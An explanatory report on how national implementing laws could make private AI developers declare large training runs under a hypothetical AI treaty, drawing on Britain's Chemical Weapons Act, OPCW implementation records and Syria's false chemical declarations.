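# How National Laws Would Carry AI Treaty Verification into Private Companies

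## How a treaty between governments comes to bind a private company

A treaty places duties on states, but much of what modern treaties try to control belongs to private companies. For example, many of the plants that could make a nerve agent precursor are ordinary chemical works. States therefore pass implementing legislation, national laws that turn their treaty obligations into duties on people and companies in their territory. The laws that implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons, are a well-developed example. A firm that handles certain chemicals must report its activities and facilities to its own government in a formal declaration. A government office called the National Authority collects these declarations and passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the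 treaty and sends inspectors. The OPCW cites the treaty's coverage of private firms as one reason national measures matter so much.

Agreements on AI would face the same gap. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), much of the work of verifying them is identifying which models, data and code a developer used, so that someone can run the agreed tests on them. A few private companies train the most capable models, and they hold the logs of computing power, the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the training data needed for this. A government that signs an AI treaty therefore makes promises about information it does not have.

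No treaty in force today verifies AI development, though several groups have drafted one. The nearest candidate is a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights. It had 21 signatories in late October 2026, of which only the European Union had ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. It needs at least four more ratifications, because five, including three by Council of Europe members, are required to bring it into force, as BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains. Even then, it would not provide for inspectors, and each party could choose how to reach private companies. The EU has declared that it will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". Talks on autonomous weapons have produced less.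 According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, the states meeting in Geneva in November gave themselves until 2028 to work on a possible accord and committed to no binding rules.

So the treaty in the following example is invented. Suppose that a group of states agree to declare every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP and to forbid any above 10²⁶. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data, and FLOP, or arithmetic operations, measure its size. A private company must declare one such run, giving its computing power, its location and the sources of its data. The company's home state, meaning the state whose law governs it and which answers for it to the other parties, has ratified the treaty. The company ran 50,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run came to

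50,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

which is over the limit. The company would prefer to write 5 × 10²⁵.

### Why the signature does not reach the company

The treaty itself does not oblige the company to write the true figure. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out how treaties work, defines a "party" as a state that has consented to be bound. *Article VII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention likewise places its duties on "each State Party", which must prohibit "natural and legal persons", meaning people and companies, from doing what the treaty forbids states to do.

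That duty is still broad. In *National implementation at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025), Richard Guthrie, who reports on the biological weapons treaty, points out that such treaties bind states, not governments. The obligations therefore survive a change of government, as they did in Syria in 2024, and cover everything that happens within the state, including what private owners do.

How a state carries out the duty depends on its constitution. In Britain, ministers can make treaties without asking Parliament, but they cannot normally use that power to change domestic law, as the UK Supreme Court explained in the Miller case of 2017. *The Relevance of Unincorporated International Law* quotes the earlier Tin Council judgment, in which the court explained that the power to make treaties does not extend to taking away individuals' rights in domestic law, and that a treaty is not part of English law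 until legislation makes it so. The usual defence of this separation, which *Dissolution of Dualism* sets out, is that it protects Parliament's role as lawmaker. If ministers could impose a reporting duty on a company by signing a treaty, they could legislate alone. Parliament therefore had to pass a Chemical Weapons Act before Britain could hold its chemical firms to the treaty's requirements.

Lawyers call a system of this kind dualist, though there is some doubt about how strict the British version is. Bjorge (2017) notes in *The Dualist System of the English Constitution and the Victorian Acquis* that the Supreme Court has left open whether certain treaty obligations could have domestic effect without Parliament's approval. It would be surprising, though, if a treaty ever made misreporting by a company a criminal offence without that approval.

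Other states are monist, meaning they treat national and international law as one system, so a treaty becomes law on ratification. The Organization for the Study of Treaty Law gives the Netherlands as an example. The OPCW's *Survey of National Implementing Legislation* (2001) allows that such a state may need no implementing law, depending on what its penal code and customs rules already contain. But it also says that most jurisdictions will need specific legislation on three matters: the prohibitions, the penalties, and the application of both to nationals abroad. This is because Article VII tells each state to enact penal legislation but fixes no sentence, so a Dutch judge could accept that the Convention is Dutch law and still have no punishment to impose under it. The OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998) states that the Convention "is not self-executing" and recalls the principle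 that an act must have been punishable when the accused committed it.

A state that ratifies a treaty but never passes the laws needed to carry it out breaches its obligations to the other parties. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars it from using its own law as an excuse. Its companies may still be acting legally.

### The five parts of a working law

For the company's figure to reach the other governments, the home state's law must specify who reports, what they report and when, how inspectors get in, what happens to those who omit information or lie, and which office passes the information on. The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) offers drafters illustrative sample clauses on all five, and the OPCW's checklist for legislators, *National implementing legislation*, covers largely the same topics.

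For one class of chemicals, the kit requires reports from any person who has produced, processed or consumed them, has operated a facility that did so, or expects to do any of these things. It notes that "person" should include companies. This breadth would matter for AI because developers often rent their chips. A law that named only the developer would miss the owner of the data centre, who may know better than anyone how many chips ran and for how long. The kit also lets the authorities demand information from anyone they have reason to believe holds something relevant. India's chemical weapons bill, whose statement of purpose Indian Kanoon reproduces, proposed compulsory registration so that the government would know whom to ask.

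Regulations under the kit specify which past, present and anticipated activities a firm must declare, by what procedure and with which documents, and they require the firm to keep records. The OPCW's checklist distinguishes an initial declaration from the annual ones that follow. Annual declarations work well for a chemical plant, which may stand for decades, but poorly for a training run. The run in the example lasted 100 days, so if it breached the treaty, the other parties would learn of it from a declaration filed the following year, long after the model existed. For training runs, verification would therefore depend mostly on the duty to declare anticipated activity.

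Under the kit's clauses, the company must admit international inspectors to the site and to relevant records, supply the data they request, allow samples and photographs, and tolerate monitoring instruments and seals. The law presumes consent unless the company objects by a deadline. If it objects, the National Authority applies for a search warrant, which the court must grant if the treaty's conditions for an inspection are met, and an appeal does not delay the inspection. In an AI data centre, the equivalent might be for inspectors to count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think states could adopt this low-technology option immediately.

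**Penalties.** A law needs to punish both missing and false declarations, or the company could avoid punishment by filing nothing or by filing a false figure of 5 × 10²⁵. The kit makes it an offence to fail to comply with the declaration rules, but states only in a footnote that this covers false or misleading information. That is a weak basis for a false-statement offence (knowingly giving the government untrue information), and a careful drafter would write the offence out. A separate clause punishes obstruction of inspectors, though a company that withholds consent commits no offence until a warrant exists. The kit leaves blank the length of imprisonment, the size of the fine and the state of mind a prosecutor must prove, though for the last it suggests a range from intent down to gross negligence. The required state of mind could decide a case about a training run, since an executive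 can always say that the engineers miscalculated.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires every party to have a National Authority but doesn't specify its size. According to the OPCW, it can be one or two people inside a ministry where there is little industry to declare, or a separate agency where there is a lot. The Indian bill gave its authority the task of checking declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness, not just forwarding them. Such an office could catch the company in the example if its staff knew the subject. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. An official who knew about the 50,000 chips and the 100 days would see that the declared run explained less than a third of what the chips could have done,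 and would ask about the other 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The office also has to protect confidential information, and the kit lets a firm designate its information as confidential while still allowing disclosure for the purposes of the treaty. AI companies would care a good deal about that clause because stolen model weights would be so valuable.

### Two links, and how each one fails

The company reports the figure to its home state (the domestic link), and the home state reports it to the other parties to the treaty (the international link).

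The domestic link fails when the company deceives its government. The company falsely declares 5 × 10²⁵, the National Authority believes it, and the government forwards the number in good faith. This has happened with weapons technology. Guthrie recalls that exposures of illicit trading networks revealed companies that were aiding proliferation without the knowledge of the authorities in their host countries. All five parts of the law bear on this failure. They let the government see the company's records, enter its premises, and punish executives who sign false declarations.

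Failures on the international link are the government's own fault. The government may fail to check the company's figures, for example by giving the job to two people with no technical training who accept whatever arrives. Or it may know that the true figure is 1.7 × 10²⁶ and report 5 × 10²⁵ to the other parties, because the company is a national champion or because the military wants the model. A government that lies can also make the chip count match the false figure, by reporting about 14,500 chips instead of 50,000. The other parties may receive the same declaration whether the company lied, the government neglected its job or the government lied.

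Domestic penalties do little when the state itself is at fault, because it also controls enforcement. Its prosecutors decide whom to charge. Its officials escort the inspectors and, under the OPCW's sample clauses, apply for the warrant on their behalf. A company whose own government asked for the false number has a complete defence in practice, if not in law. The remaining remedy is action between states. The OPCW's 1998 note points to the Executive Council, a body of member states that can ask a government to correct the problem within a set time, and to Article XII of the Convention, which provides for sanctions.

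However, a later government can prosecute what an earlier one tolerated, and another state's courts may also have jurisdiction. According to the same note, Sweden applies its law on crimes against the Convention to acts committed abroad by people of any nationality. But a Swedish prosecutor would need the suspect and the evidence, and both would probably be in the home state, which would have to agree to hand them over.

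The law may also help indirectly, by making it harder for a government to lie. Where companies must keep records and officials must check them, a false declaration needs the cooperation of engineers, lawyers and civil servants, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues say that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes is unclear and depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. They list protection from state suppression among the problems such programmes must solve. Guthrie reports an argument from the debate on biological weapons that routine international inspections also push states to keep their declarations accurate and up to date, and that without them a state has less reason to be rigorous at home.

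Which link would cause more trouble in AI depends on who is building the systems. Scher and Thiergart assume that states will be involved in the major projects of the future, and they consider well-resourced governments the main threat to any agreement. If that is right, fining a company for lying is a minor safeguard, since the company and the state would be acting together. But while private firms do the work and governments learn about it mostly from the firms themselves, the domestic link is also a real weakness, which ordinary legislation can help address.

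## How Britain collects chemical declarations from companies

Britain passed the *Chemical Weapons Act* in April 1996 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force a year later. The Act covers all five parts of a working law, and the government must report to Parliament each year on its operation. Readers can therefore trace a figure from a factory to the British National Authority, an office in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, and then to the OPCW.

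### What the Act compels

Under section 22, the Secretary of State (the responsible minister) can serve a notice on any person, including a company, demanding information that the minister has reasonable cause to believe the Convention calls for. A second type of notice requires the recipient to keep records, so that the information is available when the government asks for it. The government can serve these notices without suspecting wrongdoing, and section 21 gives it a separate power to question suspects. Section 23 allows regulations that require classes of people to identify themselves, much as India's bill proposed.

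Anyone who ignores a notice without a reasonable excuse faces a fine, but anyone who knowingly gives a false or misleading answer faces up to two years in prison, a fine or both. A company with something to hide might therefore prefer not to answer. But officials would notice, and the silence could give them grounds to ask a justice of the peace for a search warrant, which would let them seize documents and take samples.

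Because the offence must be committed "knowingly", a company can claim it made an honest mistake. The Act partly addresses this by making directors and managers guilty too if the company's offence is attributable to their neglect. Once prosecutors have shown that the company lied, they need not show that a particular director knew. But they must still prove that the company knew, which may depend on what its senior people knew.

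Britain's inspection rules are stricter than the OPCW's sample clauses, which let a company withhold consent until a court issues a warrant. The minister issues an authorisation that names the area and the inspectors, and gives them the rights of access set out in the Convention. Police officers may use reasonable force to help. If a legal challenge would delay the inspection, courts cannot hear it until the inspection is over. The only penalty for obstructing the inspectors or tampering with their instruments is a fine. The Act sets no limit on the fine in the higher courts, but a company with a valuable secret might still think it worth paying.

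British officials have no comparable right of entry. To check a figure at an ordinary chemical plant, they must get a warrant on suspicion of an offence, get the company's agreement, send another notice or accompany the OPCW. Britain therefore depends on international inspectors for most physical checks on its own companies.

In return, the Act protects what companies hand over. Anyone who discloses information about a particular business without permission faces up to two years in prison, the same maximum as for lying to the government. The Act makes exceptions for the Convention's purposes, criminal investigations and national security, among others. It makes none for the annual report to Parliament, so the report cannot normally include a company's information without that company's consent.

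Section 22 allows the minister to send companies notices but does not require it. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025), which accompany the declaration form, a company's legal obligation comes from the notice. This is a weakness, because a government that wanted to shield a company could decline to send it one.

### The three Schedules

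The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called Schedules, according to the danger they pose and how much industry uses them. A fourth group, discrete organic chemicals, is a very broad class of carbon compounds that are on none of the lists but are made in plants that could be relevant to weapons. The same department's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* gives the annual amounts that trigger each duty.

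| Group | Examples | A site declares its activity above | The OPCW may routinely inspect above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Any use needs a licence | Separate rules |
| Schedule 2, part A, starred | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, other | Amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
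| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

For Schedule 2, producing, processing and consuming a chemical all count. For Schedule 3 and the unscheduled chemicals, only production does.

Unlike the other schedules, Schedule 1 bans anyone from making, holding or using its chemicals without a licence, even for medical research. Britain as a whole may not have more than a tonne of them. Before granting a licence, officials and government scientists visit the laboratory, and a police adviser reviews its security. Eleven organisations received licences to make or use Schedule 1 chemicals in 2025. A company using a Schedule 2 chemical needs no prior approval and only has to report what it does. An AI treaty could require either licences or reports for training runs.

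### One plant's declaration

Suppose a company in Yorkshire blends 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a solvent one chemical step from mustard gas, into printing ink in 2026. Blending counts as processing, so the company exceeds both the 1-tonne threshold for declarations and the 10-tonne threshold for inspections. With 5 tonnes it would declare but face no routine inspection. With 500 kg it would still have to report to the National Authority, because Britain sets no minimum, but the OPCW would receive only a national total.

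The thresholds apply to a whole site, so the company cannot avoid them by dividing the work among three buildings. But if it divided the work between two sites that each used 6 tonnes, both would have to declare and neither would reach the inspection threshold. An AI treaty that limited each training run would have to deal with companies dividing their work in the same way.

The OPCW first learns of the 12 tonnes as a forecast. In 2025 the company receives a notice asking it to tell the National Authority, by a set date, what it expects to do in 2026. Britain must send anticipated figures for Schedule 2 at least 60 days before the year begins. For 2026 the deadline was 2 November 2025, and the National Authority sent the figures on 23 September. Britain must then submit the actual figure within 90 days of the end of the year, which for this plant means by 31 March 2027. Roughly eighteen months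 can therefore pass between the forecast and the actual figure.

The company completes the declaration online, in five parts:

- Part A covers the site and who owns and operates it.
- Part B covers each plant on the site that handles the chemical, and what else the plant makes.
- Part C covers the chemical itself, including how much the company processed, bought, sold and disposed of, for what purpose, and how much it traded with each foreign country.
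- Parts D and E cover the British companies that supplied the chemical or received it.

The department fills in much of this beforehand, such as the site's address. The company corrects these details and must enter the year's quantities itself. Someone who can verify the figures and has the authority to sign for the company must then approve the form. The company also chooses one of four levels of confidentiality. The guidance recommends the lowest appropriate level, and even information marked "not restricted" stays private unless the company agrees to its release.

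Parts D and E help the National Authority find companies that have not come forward. If the ink maker names an unfamiliar supplier, officials can write to that supplier next. These parts are less useful for catching a false quantity, because companies list which chemicals each supplier provided but not how much. Foreign trade is easier to check because the other state should declare the same shipment. A mismatch between the two figures is called a transfer discrepancy.

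The National Authority sends the declaration to the OPCW through the Secure Information Exchange, a channel for member states. If the OPCW selects the Yorkshire plant for inspection, the minister authorises the visit and British officials escort the team. The inspectors compare what happens on the site with what the company declared, and the company will need records to show where its 12 tonnes went.

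### What Britain reported in 2025

The National Authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025, nine organisations declared activity with Schedule 2 chemicals during the previous year and 66 declared production of unscheduled organic chemicals. One declared Schedule 1 activity and none declared Schedule 3 production. In a separate category, 253 organisations reported amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals too small for a full declaration. The OPCW does not routinely inspect sites that report only in this category, so only the British government checks most of these organisations.

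The OPCW carried out five inspections in Britain that year. Three were at sites making unscheduled organic chemicals, and inspectors took samples for analysis at one of them. The other two were at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, where inspectors visited the small facility that makes Schedule 1 chemicals and the store for old chemical weapons. None was at a Schedule 2 site. The OPCW praised the co-operation it received, and all five inspections ended with no unresolved issues.

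The longer record, from 1997 to 2025, gives a better idea of how often a plant like the one in Yorkshire could expect an inspection. In that time, British organisations made 348 annual declarations of past Schedule 2 activity and the OPCW carried out 48 inspections at Schedule 2 sites, or about one for every seven declarations. The rate must be higher for plants above the inspection level, since some of the declarations came from plants below it.

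The tables also show that the number of organisations declaring unscheduled organic chemicals fell from 132 in 1997 to 66 in 2025. This is probably because factories closed or cut production, but the totals would look the same if some had stopped reporting.

### Whether anyone has been prosecuted for a false declaration

Nobody in Britain seems to have been tried for making a false declaration, but the evidence is limited. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero gives three examples of past prosecutions under the Act and other laws, none of which involved a declaration. A company was prosecuted in 2007 for exporting without a licence, the first prosecution for producing a chemical weapon took place in 2010, and a man was jailed in 2015 over a ricin plot. These are only examples, and the annual report for 2025 does not discuss prosecutions.

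The main reason may well be that companies are honest. Using thiodiglycol in ink is legal, and declaring it means some paperwork and perhaps a visit, so a company has little to gain from lying. This reason would not apply to an AI treaty that capped the size of training runs, because a truthful declaration could reveal a violation.

False declarations may also have gone unnoticed. Inspectors visit only some of the sites each year, and a company can make a visit less likely by understating its use enough to fall below the inspection threshold. A clean record is weaker evidence of compliance if false declarations were unlikely to be caught.

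Inspectors sometimes find a problem that the government then handles informally. The UK government's *Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996* (2007) reports that one of the five Schedule 2 sites inspected in 2006 did not have enough records to show conclusively what had happened to the chemicals it produced. The government said there was no suspicion that chemicals had been diverted to weapons, and it responded by reminding companies of their responsibilities. That may have been proportionate, but poor records can hide a false figure as easily as they can result from carelessness, and the report does not name the site or explain how officials ruled out diversion.

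Prosecutors may also prefer to bring charges under another law. In 2018 the chemical supplier Carbosynth pleaded guilty to six counts of exporting controlled chemicals without a licence, according to *Notice to exporters 2018/10* (2018) from the Export Control Joint Unit, which handles export licences. Three of the chemicals match entries in Schedule 2, and two of those are the ingredients of BZ. The court ordered the company to pay £4,269.96. Anyone who exports a Schedule 2 chemical must also declare it, but the charges came under customs law and the notice does not mention declarations.

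Other cases never reach a court because customs officials can offer a company a financial settlement instead of prosecuting it for export offences, as the Export Control Joint Unit's *Notice to exporters 2019/02* (2019) explains. In July 2026 the same office announced in *Notice to exporters 2026/17* (2026) that Airbus Operations had paid £6,409,388 for breaches that included failing to keep accurate records of transfers of controlled technology. The case shows that a large company can break reporting rules for years without being convicted, though it is unclear whether officials could settle a false chemical declaration in the same way.

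The government may also decide not to prosecute. Outside Scotland, the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* requires the Secretary of State's consent before anyone can bring a case over a false declaration. The department that collects the declarations therefore also helps decide whether a lie goes to court. It may have good reasons to refuse, such as weak evidence or a minor error, but it may also want to avoid embarrassing itself or a major employer. A refusal would not appear in court records, and the Act does not specifically require the annual report to count refusals.

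The Act offers even less protection against a false figure that comes from the government. Its false-statement offences cover what people tell the minister, but not what the minister's officials tell the OPCW. Section 37 exempts the Crown (the state itself) from criminal liability, although a court can declare its conduct unlawful. Individual officials remain liable, so one who helped a company falsify its answer could in principle be charged. In most of the United Kingdom, prosecutors would first need a minister's consent.

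## What the chemical weapons treaty's record shows across 193 states

Britain's law has all five parts. Many of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 parties have fewer, and about a third have not reported even the basic measures. The OPCW has tracked the parties' laws and declarations for more than two decades, and no other treaty offers a better record of what happens when many governments promise to bind their own companies.

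### What the OPCW counts

Article VI of the Convention requires each state to ensure that people in its territory make, hold, trade and use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes, and to send the OPCW annual declarations. Article VII adds the duties already described on prohibitions, penalties and a National Authority, and requires each state to tell the OPCW what it has done to meet them.

Since 2013 the OPCW has scored states against seven "initial measures", listed in its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). A state's law needs the treaty's definitions, controls on listed chemicals (including reports on imports and exports), the prohibitions, the penalties, their application abroad, a power to issue detailed regulations, and a National Authority. These are the minimum for a state that has no chemical weapons and no plants to declare. States with a chemical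 industry also need "additional measures", such as rules on declaring production, access for inspectors and protection for confidential information. A state can therefore meet all seven initial measures without any power to make a company admit inspectors.

| States reporting | 2013 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any implementing law | 142 | 166 |
| A law with all the initial measures | 107 | 130 |
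| A law with some of them | 35 | 36 |
| No law, or no information | 47 | 27 |
| Full powers of access for inspectors | 95 | 118 |
| Full rules on declaring Schedule 2 production | 95 | 118 |
| Full protection for confidential information | 94 | 127 |

The record was worse in 2003, when the member states agreed on an action plan to close the gaps. By then, about 60% had told the OPCW about their laws, and about a third said their laws covered all the key areas, according to Chemical Warfare Victims Day's *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism*, a blog article. The comparison is rough because the OPCW changed its criteria in 2013.

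Only 23 more states reached full coverage between 2013 and 2025, about two a year. At that pace, the remaining 63 would take more than thirty years. By March 2026 the total had risen by one, to 131, according to an OPCW (2026) note on its work against terrorism.

The gap matters less than it appears to, because many of the 63 have little industry to control. More than half of the 63 are in Africa or the Pacific and Caribbean regions, while all 23 Eastern European parties report full coverage. By the end of 2024, 80 states had declared any industrial site, fewer than the 118 that report full powers of access. The two groups do not fully overlap, though, and the OPCW says some states with declarable plants have yet to report any additional measures.

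Few of the reasons for delay suggest bad faith. The OPCW mentions competing priorities, elections, staff turnover and a shortage of people who can draft such a law. Of the 27 states with no reported law, 25 have had a draft at some point, but the Gambia, the Niger and Somalia have dropped theirs and plan to start again. Direct persuasion sometimes works. In July 2025 the OPCW hosted a delegation from the Marshall Islands that included three members of parliament, and the country adopted its law that September.

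All these figures come from governments' own reports. Each year the OPCW sends every member a questionnaire, and in 2025 it received 136 replies. Where a government did not answer, the OPCW generally kept the previous year's entry. Only nine of the 27 states without a reported law replied. Some governments described a weaker law than they had reported the year before, and some of these changed their answers when the OPCW queried them. The number of states reporting rules for initial industrial declarations fell from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025. It seems unlikely that 18 states repealed their rules, so the earlier count was probably too high.

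The OPCW can check some answers, because 159 states have sent it the text of at least part of their legislation. At least seven of the 166 states that claim a law have sent no text. A text shows what a government could do, not what it does, so a state that has never checked a declaration or prosecuted anyone can score as well as one that regularly enforces its law. The United States counts among the 130 states with full coverage, although it passed its law late and wrote exemptions into it. A similar score for an AI treaty would identify governments that had not started, but it would give little evidence of whether the others were honest.

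### Late declarations

Declarations are a better test of whether a system works because each one has a deadline. For 2024, 90 states eventually reported that they had something to declare, and 21 of them missed the deadline of 31 March 2025, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The year before, 20 of 88 were late, so nearly a quarter missed the deadline each year (the earlier figures are from a previous OPCW report).

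By the 31 March 2026 deadline, 66 states with activities to declare had filed their declarations for 2025, down from 69 a year earlier. Another six had filed to say they had nothing to report. Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore had warned the OPCW in advance that they might have difficulties.

Many of the delays are trivial. Belgium filed its 2024 declaration one day late and Ireland two days late. But Turkmenistan filed in November 2025, and Kuwait on 30 March 2026, almost a year after the deadline. Until then, the OPCW could not use Kuwait's figures to choose sites or check trade.

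A good law does not guarantee that a state will file its declarations on time. Denmark reports full coverage of the initial measures, yet it filed its 2024 declaration late, in mid-April, and missed the 2025 deadline too. Kenya, for which the OPCW has no record of an implementing law, filed on time in both years. An office can evidently collect figures without a statute if companies cooperate or customs officials already hold the data. Without one, though, it probably can't punish a company that gives it a false figure, so the accuracy of Kenya's declarations may depend on its companies' honesty.

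Inspections give some idea of how good the declarations are. In 2024 the OPCW inspected 200 of about 5,070 eligible industrial sites, according to its annual report (OPCW, 2025). It recorded no "uncertainties", its term for doubts about compliance. But after 108 of the inspections it recommended that the state provide further information in its declarations, and errors in declarations sent three teams to plants that should not have been on the list. So more than half of the declarations that inspectors checked on site left something out, though no one appears to have been hiding anything.

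States file forecasts more reliably than reports on past activity, which is encouraging for AI, where verification would depend on forecasts. Of the 37 states that forecast activity at Schedule 2 and 3 sites for 2026, only two filed late, both by less than a week. One likely reason is that this smaller group contains most of the countries with large chemical industries and experienced officials. Most of the states that host the biggest AI developers would be similar. A forecast filed on time can still be wrong, and a company that changes its plans mid-run would have to file again.

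### Five years to update a list

In November 2019 the members of the OPCW agreed to add several groups of nerve agents, including the Novichok family, to Schedule 1, the list with the strictest controls. Because no state had to ratify the additions, the international rule changed for every state on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the OPCW notified the members.

By the end of July 2025, more than five years after the changes to the treaty, those changes applied in the domestic law of only 82 of the 193 states, according to the OPCW. Another 12 were amending their rules. The remaining 99 had either not updated their laws or not told the OPCW that they had, so the number of up-to-date states may be somewhat higher.

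The 27 states with no reported law to amend account for part of this gap. But at least 48 states with full coverage of the initial measures were also missing from the 82. All 23 Eastern European parties have full coverage, for example, but only 12 had made the changes. Even in the Western group, eight of the 29 parties were missing. Two were still amending their rules, and six had not made the changes or had not reported doing so.

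How quickly a state can adapt depends largely on how its law refers to the list. The OPCW found that some states copied the Schedules into an act, some put them in regulations, some added the chemicals to a national control list, and some refer to the Schedules as they stand in the Convention. With the last method, a change to the treaty can take effect in national law without further action. A state that copied the Schedules into an act needs its legislature to pass a technical amendment, which competes with everything else on the agenda.

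An AI treaty would probably need more frequent changes than a list of chemicals. Suppose developers find more efficient training methods, so that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a model as capable as one that used to take 10²⁵. The parties to the invented treaty then lower the declaration threshold to match. In a state whose act still sets the threshold at 10²⁵, a company that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not have to declare the run. If that state took as long to amend its act as the slower members of the OPCW, a company could complete eighteen 100-day runs, one after another, before the amendment took effect.

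A national law could be written to follow the treaty's current threshold automatically, but this would let ministers and foreign governments change what a company must do, on pain of prison, without a vote in parliament, which dualist systems exist to prevent. It would also make it harder for a company to know what the law requires on a given day. A compromise is to put the threshold in regulations that a minister can amend quickly and parliament can reject. Britain's system of notices already works somewhat like this, since officials can ask for new information without a new act. A state might accept automatic changes to declaration duties, where a mistake leads to some paperwork, but still require a vote before adding to the list of crimes.

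### When exports and imports do not match

Unlike most of a declaration, trade figures come from two governments. Each year, every state declares its exports and imports of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical, by country. The OPCW compares the exporter's total for each chemical with the importer's. If they differ by more than the declaration threshold (1 tonne for most traded Schedule 2 chemicals and 30 tonnes for Schedule 3), the OPCW records a transfer discrepancy and writes to both governments. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives the simplest case, in which one state declares an export and the other declares no import.

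Suppose that three companies in one country sell thiodiglycol, the solvent in the Yorkshire plant's ink, to buyers in another. Over the year they ship 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8 tonnes, or 2.9 tonnes in total. The exporting state's law makes a company report its exports only if they exceed 1 tonne, so the National Authority hears from the first company and declares 1.2 tonnes. The importing state collects data on every shipment and declares 2.9 tonnes. The gap is

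2.9 − 1.2 = 1.7 tonnes,

which is over the 1-tonne threshold, so the OPCW writes to both. Every company has obeyed its own country's law. The fault lies with the exporting state, which should have added up all its companies' exports before applying the threshold. Once officials find the two missing companies, the figures agree. If only the 0.9 tonnes had been missing, the gap would have been too small for the OPCW to raise.

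Differences of this kind are common. The OPCW reviewed states' explanations for the 2015 differences and found that the main causes were differing national rules and data collection methods, according to its *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017). Britain sets no minimum, for example, so its totals can include small shipments that a trading partner never counted.

The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* describes many other innocent causes. A clerk types tonnes instead of kilograms, or reads "1,500" as one and a half in a country that uses a decimal comma. A company reports the weight of a whole mixture, not of the listed chemical in it. An official records a country that the cargo only passed through. A ship leaves in December and arrives in January, so the two states declare the same cargo in different years and both years show a discrepancy.

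As a result, mismatches are normal. According to the OPCW's annual report, states declared 807 transfers above the thresholds for 2023, and 567 of them (70%) did not match. The mismatches involved 89 states. For 2019 the figure was 581 of 817 (71%), and the Stimson Center describes earlier rates as consistent with that. In 2017 the international customs system introduced separate codes for the 33 most traded scheduled chemicals, which should have made the totals easier to compile, but the mismatch rate has hardly changed since 2019.

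This makes matching a weak way to catch governments that lie. A government that concealed an export would produce one discrepancy among more than 500, and it could blame a misplaced decimal point. It could also reply that it had checked its records and found no error, which the OPCW's form allows, and the discrepancy would remain. Matching also cannot catch two governments that agree to report the same false number, or detect a chemical that never crosses a border.

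But most of the noise comes from inconsistent rules, which states could fix. If they all counted every shipment, used the same units and recorded the date of export, any remaining gap would be much more suspicious. Anyone who wants to match chip sales against AI companies' declarations should settle these definitions before the first declaration is due, since the OPCW's members have been trying to reconcile theirs for years.

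### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The OPCW verified the destruction of the chemical weapons Syria declared, but President Bashar al-Assad's government had not declared everything.

From 2014 a team from the OPCW compared Syria's declaration with samples, documents and interviews, and it raised 26 issues with Syria's National Authority. By the end of 2024 it had resolved seven, according to the OPCW. In the meantime Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities, work on six more chemical agents and a large number of munitions. The government seems to have admitted little beyond what the inspectors could already show. Inspectors also found a Schedule 2 chemical at a state research centre in 2018, and six years later they still had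 no explanation that would let them close the question.

The attacks supplied the strongest evidence that Syria's declaration was incomplete. In April 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once at Al-Lataminah in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council inferred from the attacks that Syria had not declared or destroyed all its chemical weapons, as Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, an opinion article for the Syrian Network for Human Rights. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to disclose the rest. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the other member states suspended its right to vote and to hold office in the OPCW. Syria still did not make a full declaration.

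Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities let in OPCW inspectors, who visited more than 20 locations and collected over 6,000 documents between March 2025 and early 2026. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the finds a "momentous discovery" when she addressed the Security Council, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

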